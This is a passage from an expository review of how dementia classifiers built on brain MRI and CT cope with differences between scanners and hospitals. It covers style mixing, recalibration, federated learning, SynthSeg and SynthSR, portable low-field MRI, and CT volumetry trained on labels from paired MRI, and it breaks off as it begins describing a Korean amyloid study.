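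MixStyle varies the features instead of the scans. Within a network, each filter produces a map of values for every scan. The average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of that map depend partly on the scan's contrast and brightness, so MixStyle blends them with the values *μ*′ and *σ*′ from another person's scan:

1. It draws a random weight *w* between 0 and 1.
2. It calculates *μ*ₘ = *wμ* + (1 − *w*)*μ*′ and *σ*ₘ = *wσ* + (1 − *w*)*σ*′.
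3. It replaces each value *x* in the map with *σ*ₘ × (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *μ*ₘ.

For example, if one map has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, another has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and *w* is 0.7, the new average is 2.6 and the new standard deviation is 1.3. A value of 3 in the first map becomes 3.9, which is still one standard deviation above average, so the anatomical pattern is preserved.

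In *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026) extended the method to skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are. Their version adds a term proportional to the blended skewness and to the cube of (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, which changes extreme values most. They trained a three-dimensional network on 4,647 people from NACC to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's. They tested it on 3,126 people from ADNI, AIBL and OASIS-3 without using those cohorts to choose any settings.

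| Macro-F1, average of three training runs | ADNI | AIBL | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without style mixing | 0.508 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| MixStyle | 0.476 | 0.538 | 0.518 |
| MixStyle extended with skewness | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.540 |

The extended version raised macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the three classes, by 2.4 points on average, with most of the gain coming from AIBL. Plain MixStyle did worse than no mixing on all three cohorts. When Batool and colleagues repeated the main comparison with ten training runs, the average gain was 3.8 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain was statistically significant on ADNI and AIBL but not on OASIS-3, which had only 27 people with mild cognitive impairment.

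The gain from style mixing is probably real, but it is small next to the remaining errors. On ADNI, sensitivity averaged over the three classes rose from 56.3% to 57.5%, where chance is 33%. Some of these errors can't come from the scanners, because the cohorts used different criteria for the Alzheimer's label. ADNI and AIBL accepted a Clinical Dementia Rating of 0.5, while NACC and OASIS-3 required a higher one. The same person could therefore get different labels in different cohorts, which style mixing can't correct.

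### A small labelled sample from the hospital

Local diagnoses allow more direct corrections, the simplest of which is to move the cut-off to suit the scores at the new hospital. This takes many patients with the disease. An estimated sensitivity of 90% has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points with 20 such patients and 3 points with 100. In a clinic where one person in ten is ill, finding 100 patients with the disease means checking the records of about 1,000 people.

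Recalibration adjusts the probabilities themselves. A common form fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the local cases:

ln(new odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(old odds).

The first number shifts all the predictions up or down, and the second, *b*, makes them more or less extreme. With *b* = 1, this has the same form as the correction for a known change in prevalence, but the hospital estimates the shift from its own cases. Recalibration suits the error in *AdaptAD*, where the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was between 0.24 and 0.27 on OASIS-3. Since the predictions were too high throughout, the average prediction must have been about 25 percentage points above the true rate, and a single downward shift could largely remove that error. As long as *b* is positive, recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't help a network that no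 longer distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it.

Fine-tuning continues the training on local cases and can change how the network ranks cases, but it has many more weights to set than calibration does. *A Multi-site Study of a Breast Density Deep Learning Model* (2020) compared these methods on mammograms from two sites and found that the best one depended on the number of local images. Calibration with 8 parameters suited the smallest samples, calibration with 20 suited larger ones, and fine-tuning 2,052 parameters needed the most images. With fewer than about 100 images, some methods made the results worse.

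Fine-tuning on very few images can make a network less accurate. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026), fine-tuning an ultrasound network on two images from a new handheld probe raised its average error from 9.49 to 11.79 mm. Results also varied widely between random samples of the same size, though the spread fell from 12.87 to 5.72 mm as the samples grew. The labels also limited accuracy, because the tracings used for training differed from the hospital's own measurements by 10.44 mm on average. Dementia diagnoses taken from hospital records would limit a neuroimaging classifier in a similar way.

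Evidence from brain imaging is thinner, and much of it concerns tasks other than diagnosis:

- About 20 healthy local people, spread across the age range, consistently improved brain charts at an unseen site in *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026). These charts show how a person's brain measurements compare with those of others of the same age. Twenty people gave half to three-quarters of the gain from five times as many.
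- A network that generates PET images from MRI kept its image quality when *Diffusion Bridge Networks Simulate Clinical-grade PET from MRI for Dementia Diagnostics* (2025) cut the local fine-tuning set from 196 cases to 19.
- With functional MRI from only 64 participants, *Towards Clinical Diagnoses* reports about 77% accuracy for Alzheimer's after transfer learning. The same network trained from scratch did no better than chance.
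- Fine-tuning a large pretrained model on ADNI took far more data in *Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), where accuracy rose from 63.1% with 500 MRIs to 81.3% with 2,000.

These figures suggest that a few dozen people may be enough to correct a systematic shift, while retraining the network to recognize the disease takes hundreds or more. None of the four studies establishes how many cases a dementia classifier needs at an ordinary hospital.

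If local diagnoses are missing, other labels can partly replace them. *Embracing the Disharmony in Medical Imaging* (2021) adapts a network by training it to predict age, gender and race at the new site, since hospitals record these routinely and they are related to the diagnosis. This improved classification of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

### Adapting without sharing scans

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans, so in federated learning each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own computers and sends only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. Federated learning conflicts with site unlearning, because a site predictor needs examples from every site. *FedHarmony* (2022) solves this by having each hospital share only the mean and standard deviation of each feature. *HarmonyTM* adds harmonisation to a system that sends one network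 from centre to centre. It reduced the scanner information in the features and improved Parkinson's disease classification.

*UG-FedDA* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treated the ADNI, AIBL and OASIS datasets as three hospitals. Its method aligns features across sites and gives less weight to sites where the network is uncertain. It had the highest accuracy in eight of nine comparisons with other federated methods, but the gains partly reflect where the classification cut-off fell. In separating Alzheimer's from normal cognition on OASIS, it identified 78% of patients, compared with 62% for the next best method, but its AUC was 0.834, compared with 0.838 for another method. In separating Alzheimer's from mild cognitive impairment, also on OASIS, it reached 79.5% accuracy and 99.3% sensitivity, but its AUC was only 0.61. Alzheimer's patients made up 76% of that group, so labelling everyone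 as having Alzheimer's would have given 76% accuracy.

In *SCAN* (2026), hospitals keep a shared network unchanged and add local prototypes, which are representative features for each diagnosis. The prototypes greatly improved classification at several unseen sites. Adding contributions from other sites helped little, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the hospital's own cases.

### The gains reported in 83 studies

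In their 2026 review, Huang and colleagues found 31 studies that used MRI or PET. Several of the MRI studies reported that adaptation raised accuracy on the new data by about 5 to 22 percentage points. Each study compared the adapted network with its own baseline, so a large gain may reflect a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues do not treat this range as typical.

The two largest gains, of 20 and 22 points, came from adapting ADNI-trained classifiers to the private Tongji collection. One table in the review lists both studies as using labelled target scans, but another classes the 22-point study as unsupervised. Gains between public cohorts were smaller, such as 10.9 points from OASIS to ADNI and about 8 points in a study of ADNI, AIBL and OASIS.

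According to the review's table of study designs, only 15 of the 31 studies tested a network on a separate cohort, and most of those moved from one research collection to another. This is largely because measuring a method's benefit requires diagnoses from the new site, even if the method can work without them. Research cohorts provide carefully assigned diagnoses and scans that other teams can request, while using a hospital archive requires privacy approvals and a search through medical records. Most of the studies also separated Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal people, which is easier than distinguishing the groups seen in a memory clinic.

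Choosing *λ* is another weak point because, without diagnoses from the new site, developers can't tell which value works best there. If they choose it by accuracy on the test scans, their accuracy estimate is too high. Huang and colleagues count such tuning as data leakage and note that many studies don't report how they prevented leakage. One study in their review reports 99% accuracy after fine-tuning a network from ADNI's 1.5T scans to its 3T scans, but doesn't explain how it divided participants between training and test sets. ADNI scanned some participants at both field strengths, so a network could reach that accuracy partly by recognising individuals.

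## Training on synthetic images of random contrast and resolution

Most of the methods described so far depend on real scans from several sites, so they prepare a network only for scanners similar to those in the training data. Domain randomisation instead trains a network on artificial scans. A program chooses their contrast, resolution and artefacts at random, from a much wider range than real scanners produce. Unlike ordinary augmentation, it needs no real scans during training, only labelled maps of brain anatomy. The best-known tool, SynthSeg, outlines brain structures on almost any MRI. It doesn't make a diagnosis, but a small classifier can use the volumes of those structures to do so.

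### Making a training image from a labelled brain

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023), in *SynthSeg*, began with 1,020 label maps, three-dimensional images in which each voxel holds the name of a structure instead of a brightness. Experts had drawn 20 of them by hand. Software had produced the rest from scans of 500 young adults and 500 ADNI participants. At every training step, the program does the following:

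1. It picks a map at random, then rotates, stretches, shears and shifts it, and bends it smoothly.
2. For each structure, it draws an average brightness *μ* between 0 and 255 and a spread *σ* between 0 and 35. Every voxel in the structure gets the value *μ* + *σ* × noise, with new noise for each voxel.
3. It multiplies the image by a smooth pattern that imitates uneven coil brightness. To make the pattern, it draws a 4 × 4 × 4 block of random numbers, enlarges the block to the size of the head and takes the exponential, which keeps all values positive.
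4. It rescales the brightness to run from 0 to 1 and raises every value to a random power, which changes the contrast again.
5. It chooses a slice direction, a spacing between slices and a slice thickness no greater than the spacing. It blurs the image to imitate the thickness, keeps only slices at the chosen spacing, and interpolates back to 1 mm voxels.
6. It passes the image through the network and compares the result with the bent map from step 1, which is still sharp at 1 mm.

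The loss in step 6 is based on the Dice score. For each structure, it falls as 2Σ*YT* / Σ(*Y*² + *T*²) rises, where *Y* is the predicted probability that a voxel belongs to the structure, and *T* is 1 inside the structure and 0 outside. Each structure counts equally, so small ones such as the hippocampus affect the loss as much as large ones. Training took 300,000 steps, each with a new image, and about a week on one graphics processor.

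The program leaves out the skull and other tissue around the brain half of the time, so the network can handle scans with or without skull-stripping. It also adds white matter lesions to half of the maps.

The image is generated from the map, so the two match exactly even if the software outlined the original person's brain badly. Hoffmann counts this among the method's main advantages. Systematic errors in the maps could still matter a little, because a network trained on maps with oversized hippocampi would learn the wrong typical hippocampus size.

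### Why unrealistic images help

Each structure gets its own random brightness, so grey matter is brighter than white matter in about half of the training images. A rule such as "white matter is brighter" works on T1-weighted research scans but fails on those images, so the network has to rely on what stays the same, such as the shapes and relative positions of structures. In the notation used earlier for acquisition shift, the training data cover such a broad range of P(X | Z), the appearance of a given brain in a scan, that a real scanner falls within it.

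Billot and colleagues found that more realistic synthetic images made the network less accurate. They retrained it for each type of test scan, using synthetic images that imitated that type's contrast and resolution. These specialised versions scored 2.6 Dice points lower on average than the general one (a Dice point is 0.01). A simulation always contains some errors, for instance in how a real scanner's slices blend into each other, and a network trained on one narrow simulation probably learns those errors too.

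The brightness range must also be wide enough. Limiting average brightness to between 10 and 240, with a slightly smaller spread, made almost no difference, but limiting it to between 50 and 200, with a still smaller spread, lowered performance by 2.1 points. Leaving out the random bending lowered it by 4.3 points, and leaving out uneven brightness lowered it by 3.7.

Randomly bending the maps cannot fully imitate disease, however. On most test sets, accuracy levelled off after about five hand-drawn maps. But adding the 1,000 automated maps, half of them from older people in ADNI, raised the score by 4.7 points for the 30 ADNI participants with the largest ventricles. Domain randomisation therefore handles differences between scanners, but the training maps still have to include brains like those of the patients.

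### SynthSeg on research and hospital scans

On the kind of T1-weighted research scan that conventional networks were trained on, SynthSeg had a Dice score of 0.88, against 0.91 for those networks. On other T1-weighted collections, it beat a conventional network of the same design by 2.5 points on average. On ADNI's FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices, it scored about 0.78, while SAMSEG, an older program that estimates each tissue's brightness from the scan itself, scored 0.64. The reference outlines for many of these tests came from FreeSurfer, which has a Dice score of only 0.85 to 0.88 against human tracing, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little.

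Hospital scans were harder. SynthSeg often failed when a scan had heavy noise, poor contrast or very thick slices. Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI*, built a successor, SynthSeg+, that divides the job between several networks:

1. One network separates the brain into four broad tissue classes.
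2. Another corrects implausible shapes in the result. It learned to do this from the mistakes that the tissue network made on deliberately damaged scans.
3. A third network uses both the scan and the corrected classes to outline 31 structures, and a fourth divides the cortex into 68 regions.
4. A final network looks only at the finished outlines and predicts the Dice score for ten regions. The software rejects a region with a predicted score below 0.65.

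On 500 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, SynthSeg+ had an average Dice score of 0.76. It scored 23.5 points higher than SynthSeg on the scans where SynthSeg had failed badly, and 2.4 points higher where SynthSeg had worked. The 500 scans were probably easier to segment than the hospital's average scan. They came from the 62 examinations that included a T1-weighted scan with 1 mm voxels, which the team needed as a reference, and exclude 138 scans that the team dropped because the reference outlines had visible errors.

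The team then added 94 nearly unusable scans, some of which showed only part of the head or even the wrong organ. An expert rejected 18.2% of the 594 results, or 4.9% without those scans. The automatic check accepted 99.9% of the good results and caught 90.6% of the 108 bad ones, so it would have missed about 10. That is a small number for a study of ageing across thousands of scans, but each missed result could give a patient a wrong diagnosis.

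### SynthSR

Software built for T1-weighted research scans can't use SynthSeg's outlines as input. SynthSR, a related network, turns a hospital scan of almost any contrast and slice thickness into a T1-weighted image with 1 mm voxels. Unlike most of the translators described earlier, it works on new scanners without retraining.

Iglesias, Billot and colleagues (2023), in *SynthSR*, tested it on 435 hospital scans from 41 patients who also had a real 1 mm T1-weighted scan. They measured brain volumes with FreeSurfer on the real and generated images. For the hippocampus, the correlation between the two depended heavily on the spacing between slices:

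| Spacing between slices | Scans | Correlation, hippocampus | Correlation, ventricles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 mm | 197 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 4 to 6 mm | 110 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| More than 6 mm | 128 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.56 means that the generated image accounts for only about 31% of the variation in hippocampal volume between scans. Taking the median across each patient's roughly eleven scans raised the hippocampal correlation from 0.76 overall to 0.89. A hospital that wants to measure the hippocampus should therefore use every scan from the examination, including those that a T1-based classifier would ignore.

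### From volumes to a diagnosis

Cheng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Brain MRI signatures across sex and CSF Alzheimer's disease biomarkers*, show how researchers can build a classifier on such measurements. They studied 306 patients of a Boston hospital group who had had a lumbar puncture, which allowed the team to classify them by the amyloid and tau proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease. The steps were:

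1. SynthSeg+ measured each scan, and the team kept scans with an average quality score above 0.65 across the deep brain structures.
2. They averaged the volumes from all of a patient's usable scans in one session, divided them by the volume inside the skull and combined the left and right sides. This left 52 numbers per patient.
3. They rescaled each number to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
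4. They trained logistic regressions and a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on 75% of the patients and set aside the rest for testing.

A logistic regression calculates the odds of disease as e^(*b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*₅₂*v*₅₂), where each *v* is a volume and each *w* is a weight. It has 53 numbers to learn, compared with the hundreds of thousands or millions in a typical image network, so a few hundred local patients may be enough. But Cheng and colleagues chose the volumes by testing for group differences, apparently before setting the test patients aside. If so, the test results would be too favourable.

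The simplest classifier uses only hippocampal volume. Billot and colleagues tested SynthSeg+ this way on 50 Alzheimer's patients and 50 controls from ADNI, adjusting the volumes for age, sex and head size. Iglesias and colleagues tested SynthSR on what appears to be the same group, but they measured the hippocampus with FSL and don't describe the same adjustment. The table gives the AUC.

| Measurement of the hippocampus | T1-weighted scan, 1 mm | FLAIR scan, 5 mm slices |
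|---|---|---|
| FreeSurfer | 0.895 | not possible |
| SynthSeg | 0.898 | 0.876 |
| SynthSeg+ | 0.891 | 0.872 |
| FSL (on SynthSR's output for FLAIR) | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The loss from using thick FLAIR slices is small, considering that the hippocampus appears in only two to four of them. A translator trained on real pairs of FLAIR and T1-weighted scans scored only about two AUC points higher than SynthSR.

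The AUCs for SynthSeg+ may be too high. The average volumes of patients and controls differed by 1.36 standard deviations on T1-weighted scans and 1.20 on FLAIR scans. If the volumes in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUCs of 0.83 and 0.80, and to balanced accuracies of about 75% and 73% at the best cut-off. With 50 people in each group, an AUC near 0.87 also has a margin of error of about 0.07.

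None of these Alzheimer's tests included a network trained end to end on whole scans, so the two approaches can only be compared indirectly. Song and colleagues' end-to-end Samsung network had an AUC of 0.940 on ADNI's high-resolution scans and 0.875 on simulated 5 mm slices. Hippocampal volume alone, measured with SynthSeg+, had an AUC of 0.891 on high-resolution scans and 0.872 on thick slices. The network was apparently better on high-resolution scans and about equal on thick slices, but the participants differed, and the simulated slices were sharper than real ones. A fair test would run both kinds of classifier on the same hospital patients.

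### NeuroFM

Volumes leave out much of what a scan shows. A representation model instead turns the scan into a longer list of features that can serve many tasks. Dibble, Dalby and colleagues (2026) trained one, called NeuroFM, on 100,000 synthetic scans of healthy brains. It learned to predict age, sex, total brain volume and lateral ventricle volume, with no diagnoses in its training data. They evaluated it on 136,361 real scans from several cohorts. A linear model using NeuroFM's features could predict clinical and cognitive measures, and estimate the risk of dementia years before diagnosis.

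Unlike SynthSeg's, NeuroFM's synthetic images imitate ordinary T1-weighted scans at 3T and came from a generator trained on UK Biobank scans, according to Hugging Face's *NeuroFM* page. Their contrast isn't random, so NeuroFM's success on real scans is not evidence for domain randomisation. According to the page, the model may not work on scans with very different settings and is unsuitable for diagnosing individuals. The listed average error of 3.2 to 3.4 years in predicted age comes from synthetic scans held back from the same collection, which are much more like the training data than a hospital's scans are.

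Because NeuroFM was trained without diagnoses, it can't have learned to associate a particular scanner with a particular disease. The linear model trained on its features can still learn this association from local data if those features contain information about the scanner. NeuroFM also requires skull-stripped images, and Tinauer and Langkammer's experiments showed that skull-stripping can itself create a shortcut.

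### Portable low-field MRI

Portable scanners are a demanding test of these tools. The Hyperfine scanner's 0.064T field, less than a twentieth of that of a 1.5T machine, makes it cheaper and easier to install but also makes its images noisier and coarser. *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance imaging for evaluation of Alzheimer's disease* (Sorby-Adams, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that hippocampal volumes from low-field images agreed with those from conventional MRI when the low-field voxels measured 3 mm or less on each side.

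Farnan, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting patterns of atrophy in cognitively impaired individuals using portable, low-field MRI*, scanned 97 people on the portable machine and compared the results with their conventional FLAIR scans at 1.5T or 3T. The group included 25 healthy volunteers, 28 people with mild cognitive impairment, 22 with Alzheimer's dementia, and 22 with cognitive impairment and vascular risk factors such as high blood pressure. The team measured both sets of scans with WMH-SynthSeg, a version of SynthSeg that also outlines white matter lesions.

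Agreement was good for most structures. The correlation between the two scanners was 0.87 for the hippocampus, 0.92 for the cortex and 0.59 for the ventral diencephalon, a small region deep in the brain. The typical difference in volume was 1.3% for white matter and 10.1% for the putamen. The outlines of white matter lesions overlapped poorly, with a Dice score of 0.52, although their total volumes correlated at 0.88.

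Two features of the design make this agreement look better than it would be within a memory clinic. The healthy volunteers were 29 years old on average and the patients between 64 and 72, which widens the range of brain volumes and so raises the correlation even if the measurement error stays the same. The same program measured both scans, so any mistake it repeated counted as agreement.

Farnan and colleagues found a smaller hippocampus, amygdala and cortex in people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's than in the vascular group, at both field strengths. However, they scanned the vascular patients at Yale on an older version of the hardware and all the others in Boston, so diagnosis was completely confounded with site. They acknowledge this limitation but argue that hardware effects are smaller than the differences they measured. That is plausible for the hippocampus, given the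 similar result on conventional scanners, though the vascular patients were also seven or eight years younger.

Other samples are smaller. *Portable, Low‐field MRI for Alzheimer's Disease* (Kimberly, 2025) describes 45 patients and 23 controls whose conventional and low-field scans were eight months apart on average. At the shrinkage rate given earlier for Alzheimer's patients, the hippocampus would lose about 3% of its volume in that time, so some of the disagreement between scanners would be real change. Matthew Rosen, a co-author of both Farnan's and Sorby-Adams's studies, founded Hyperfine and holds shares in it, according to Mass General Brigham. The hospital system also says the company had no role in the 2024 study's design or analysis.

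### Lesions, texture and overlapping diseases

In SynthSeg's training images, each structure has one average brightness plus random noise. Real tissue also has texture, which disease may change before the structure shrinks. Training on the synthetic images doesn't teach a network to detect such changes, and volume measurements wouldn't show them. An end-to-end classifier can use texture, but texture also varies between scanners, so the classifier may rely on scanner differences instead of signs of disease.

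Lesions are a problem if the maps have no label for them. When Billot and colleagues left white matter lesions out of SynthSeg's training, accuracy fell by 3.9 Dice points, mainly on scans of older people. SynthSR fills lesions with normal-looking tissue so that programs such as FreeSurfer don't fail on them. This didn't hide shrinkage in the Alzheimer's test, where the AUC was 0.76 with filling and 0.75 without it. But filling can erase a stroke that a doctor needs to see to recognise vascular dementia, so a classifier for several types of dementia should also receive the original scan.

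Accurate volumes also can't distinguish diseases that shrink the same structures. Farnan and colleagues expected the vascular group to have more white matter lesions than the Alzheimer's group, but found the opposite. Many of the Alzheimer's patients had vascular risk factors, and nobody had tested the vascular patients for amyloid, so some of them may have had Alzheimer's disease. A classifier trained on these patients' lesion volumes would associate more lesions with Alzheimer's, and could misclassify people with purely vascular dementia on any scanner.

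## Moving from MRI to CT

SynthSeg and similar tools work on many kinds of MRI, but many people with suspected dementia never have an MRI. CT is faster and cheaper, and it suits patients with metal implants or a fear of enclosed spaces. In many places, especially in Europe, it is the first scan doctors order, as Yim, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *CT-derived brain volumes and plasma p-Tau217 for risk stratification of amyloid positivity*. Hospitals also give CT scans to many older people after a fall. Doctors use these scans mainly to rule out bleeding, tumours and other conditions that need different treatment, and they judge brain shrinkage by eye, if at all.

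### Why an MRI-trained network fails on CT

Each tissue weakens an X-ray beam at a certain rate per centimetre, its attenuation coefficient *μ*. A CT scanner converts this rate to Hounsfield units (HU):

HU = 1000 × (*μ* − *μ*(water)) / (*μ*(water) − *μ*(air))

Typical values are about 38 HU for grey matter, 30 for white matter and 10 for the fluid around the brain. Since *μ*(air) is almost zero, grey matter absorbs X-rays about 3.8% more strongly than water, and white matter about 3.0% more strongly. A beam that passes through one centimetre of grey matter is therefore only about 0.15% weaker than one that passes through one centimetre of white matter.

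On a T1-weighted MRI, white matter is clearly brighter than grey matter and the skull is dark. On CT, grey matter is slightly brighter than white matter and the skull is by far the brightest part of the head. The filters a network learns from T1-weighted images therefore don't match the contrast in CT.

The usual rescaling makes this worse. If air at −1000 HU becomes 0 and dense bone at 2000 HU becomes 1, the gap between grey and white matter is only 0.3% of the range. Radiologists avoid the problem with a brightness window, which spreads a chosen range of HU over the whole grey scale and sets everything outside it to black or white. The table shows three common windows.

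| Window | Range (HU) | Gap between grey and white matter | Gap between grey matter and fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0 to 80 | 10% of the range | 35% |
| Subdural (for blood under the skull) | −20 to 180 | 4% | 14% |
| Bone | −800 to 2000 | 0.3% | 1% |

A window makes the difference visible but doesn't remove noise, which comes from the limited number of X-ray photons reaching the detector. At the same dose, a 1 mm slice collects a fifth as many photons as a 5 mm slice, so its noise is √5, or about 2.2, times as high. If the 5 mm slice has noise of 4 HU, the 1 mm slice has about 9 HU, which is more than the 8 HU difference between the two tissues. Hospitals therefore often store thick slices, and the hippocampus appears in only a few of them.

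The image also depends on the reconstruction kernel, a filter that the computer applies to the X-ray measurements before it builds the image. A soft kernel reduces noise but blurs edges, while a sharp kernel, useful for looking at bone, sharpens edges but increases noise. A hospital may store both versions of one examination, so two images from the same scan can differ as much as images from two scanners.

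Beam hardening particularly affects the area around the hippocampus. An X-ray beam contains a mixture of energies, and bone absorbs the low ones first. The rest of the beam penetrates more easily, which is reconstructed as weaker absorption, so dark bands appear between dense parts of the skull. Two of the densest parts lie just below the temporal lobes. Scanner software only partly corrects the effect.

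Acquisition shift also affects CT, even though CT values are calibrated in Hounsfield units. Calibration fixes the values for water and air, but the values for other tissues still depend on the beam's energy. Fransson, Winzell and colleagues (2025), in *Dual energy CT and deep learning for an automated volumetric segmentation*, note that CT numbers vary between patients, scanners and protocols, which has made it difficult to separate tissues with fixed thresholds.

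On CT, fluid is much easier to see than the border between grey and white matter. One side of the hippocampus faces the temporal horn, a narrow branch of the ventricles that widens as the hippocampus shrinks. CT can therefore show shrinkage indirectly, through the size of the fluid spaces, even where it can't show the outline of the hippocampus.

### Labels carried over from paired MRI

*Deep learning from MRI-derived labels enables automatic brain tissue classification* (2021) reports that researchers had rarely used CT to measure brain tissue because they considered its contrast insufficient. The same lack of contrast would hamper an expert tracing grey matter on CT, so the Gothenburg group behind the paper had software trace the tissue on an MRI of the same person instead.

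Srikrishna, Heckemann and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Two-Dimensional- and Three-Dimensional-Based U-Net Architectures*, used 744 people aged about 70 who had a CT and a 3T MRI on the same day. The method has five steps:

1. SPM12, a standard brain-imaging program, divides each T1-weighted MRI into grey matter, white matter and fluid.
2. The program shifts and rotates the MRI to fit the CT. It looks for the position with the highest normalised mutual information, a measure of how well the brightness in one image predicts the brightness at the same place in the other. The two images therefore don't need to have similar contrast. The team discarded 10 pairs that were visibly misaligned.
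3. Software limits the CT values to the range from 0 to 100 HU.
4. A U-Net receives the CT slices and learns to reproduce the tissue maps from the MRI. The team trained one two-dimensional U-Net per tissue on 400 people and used another 100 for tuning.
5. Each voxel goes to the tissue whose U-Net gives the highest value.

The finished program needs only the CT. The team compared it with a three-dimensional U-Net that handled all the tissues at once, using scans from 234 other people.

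| Tissue | Dice, slice by slice | Dice, three-dimensional | Volume correlation with MRI, slice by slice | Volume correlation with MRI, three-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| White matter | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Fluid | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The CT voxels were 0.5 mm wide but 5 mm tall, so neighbouring slices have little in common and a three-dimensional filter gains little from them. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the three-dimensional network also had less information about position in the head. To save memory, it worked on blocks covering a sixteenth of each slice.

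Some of the remaining disagreement comes from imperfect alignment of the two scans. The cortex is roughly 2.5 mm thick, so if two perfect outlines of it are offset by 1 mm, their Dice score is only 0.6. The correlations probably make the CT volumes look more useful for measuring disease than they are. People with large heads have more of every tissue, so even a program that measured little except head size would produce volumes that correlate with those from MRI.

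The volume errors are harder to dismiss. Srikrishna and colleagues divided the difference between the CT and MRI grey matter volumes by their sum and obtained 0.07. This means the volumes differed by 14% of their average. For white matter, the difference was 6%. Even constant biases of these sizes would make a cut-off taken from MRI unusable on CT.

### From tissue volumes to dementia

*CT-based volumetric measures obtained through deep learning* (2023) tested whether such volumes indicate disease. It used 917 CT and 744 MRI scans from the Gothenburg cohort, plus 204 CT and 241 MRI scans from a memory clinic cohort in Singapore. The researchers calculated six measures from each CT. According to Healthcare in Europe, some were brain or grey matter volumes adjusted for the amount of fluid. The quality of the tissue maps was consistent across the two cohorts, which is encouraging because the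 method was trained on scans of 70-year-olds in one Swedish city.

The preprint of *Assessing the clinical application of deep learning derived CT volumetric measures* gives AUCs for separating each group of patients in Singapore from cognitively healthy people. Prodromal means that symptoms have started but do not yet amount to dementia.

| Group compared with healthy people | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
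|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Vascular dementia | 0.91 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Prodromal Alzheimer's disease | 0.73 | 0.62–0.85 |
| Prodromal vascular dementia | 0.70 | 0.51–0.81 |

The researchers found that volumes from CT were about as accurate as volumes from MRI. Automated CT and MRI measurements also agreed better with each other than doctors' visual ratings of the two scans did. This supports using CT to measure overall shrinkage. But healthy people are the easiest comparison group, as in the Dutch memory clinics. The two kinds of dementia also have almost the same AUC against healthy people, so these figures don't show whether the volumes can distinguish them.

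Normal pressure hydrocephalus is a better match for what CT shows. Fluid enlarges the ventricles and causes problems with walking, thinking and bladder control. The condition affects an estimated 1.5 to 3.7% of people over 65, and surgeons can treat it with a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. Doctors usually judge how enlarged the ventricles are by the Evans' index, the greatest width of their front horns divided by the inner width of the skull, but this captures only one dimension of a complicated shape.

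Srikrishna, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing CT-based volumetric analysis via deep learning for idiopathic normal pressure hydrocephalus*, trained a U-Net to outline the ventricles instead. They first trained it on 734 of the Gothenburg pairs, using outlines that FreeSurfer had drawn on the MRI. Almost all of these people were healthy, so few had badly enlarged ventricles. They then continued training on 62 CT scans from 33 patients in Uppsala, whose ventricles three raters had outlined by hand.

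The ventricles filled 11% of the space inside the skull in patients and 4% in the Gothenburg cohort. This ratio separated the cohort from the Uppsala patients with an AUC of 0.99, and from 41 patients from Rostock, Germany, and Birmingham, Alabama, with an AUC of 0.97. The U-Net's volumes correlated with manual ones at 0.93 before shunt surgery and 0.92 after it. Being able to measure volumes after surgery is an advantage over MRI, because the shunt's valve distorts the surrounding MR image.

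The comparison group in every test came from Gothenburg and all the patients came from elsewhere, so differences between the groups could reflect site as well as diagnosis. This probably matters little for the main measure, ventricular volume, because no plausible scanner difference would nearly triple it. The U-Net overestimated the volume by 24% in the Uppsala patients and 15% in Gothenburg, but correcting both errors would only lower the ratio between the groups from about 2.8 to about 2.5.

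The study's measure of overall shrinkage is more doubtful. The brain filled 74% of the skull in the healthy Gothenburg cohort, 65% in the Uppsala patients and 71% in the patients from the two external clinics. The external patients were therefore closer to the healthy cohort than to the Uppsala patients, who had the same disease. Srikrishna and colleagues suggest that anatomy or scanners could explain the variation. They also warn that comparing established hydrocephalus with healthy controls exaggerates diagnostic accuracy. Doctors would more often need to distinguish it from Alzheimer's disease, which also enlarges the ventricles.

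According to the University of Gothenburg's *Smarter CT scans may approach the level of MRI*, the group is now developing its software with clinics in Sweden, the UK and the US and with a company, a step needed for regulatory approval.

Transferring labels from MRI to CT requires people who have had both scans, and few have. Fransson and colleagues considered 1,474 patients at a Swedish hospital and found only 75 with a suitable CT and a T1-weighted MRI. They excluded 36 of these because the scans showed disease. A network trained on the rest has few examples of the shrunken or damaged brains found in a dementia clinic.

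### Korean work on CT shrinkage and amyloid

Researchers in South Korea have also trained CT segmentation models on tissue labels from MRI, including Son, Ahn and Lee in *Deep Learning Based Automated Brain Segmentation from Computed Tomography Scans*. Yim and colleagues went further and tested whether brain shrinkage on CT can help predict a positive amyloid PET scan, which shows the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease. Their 616 participants had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, and 63.9% had a positive PET scan.

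The procedure has two stages:

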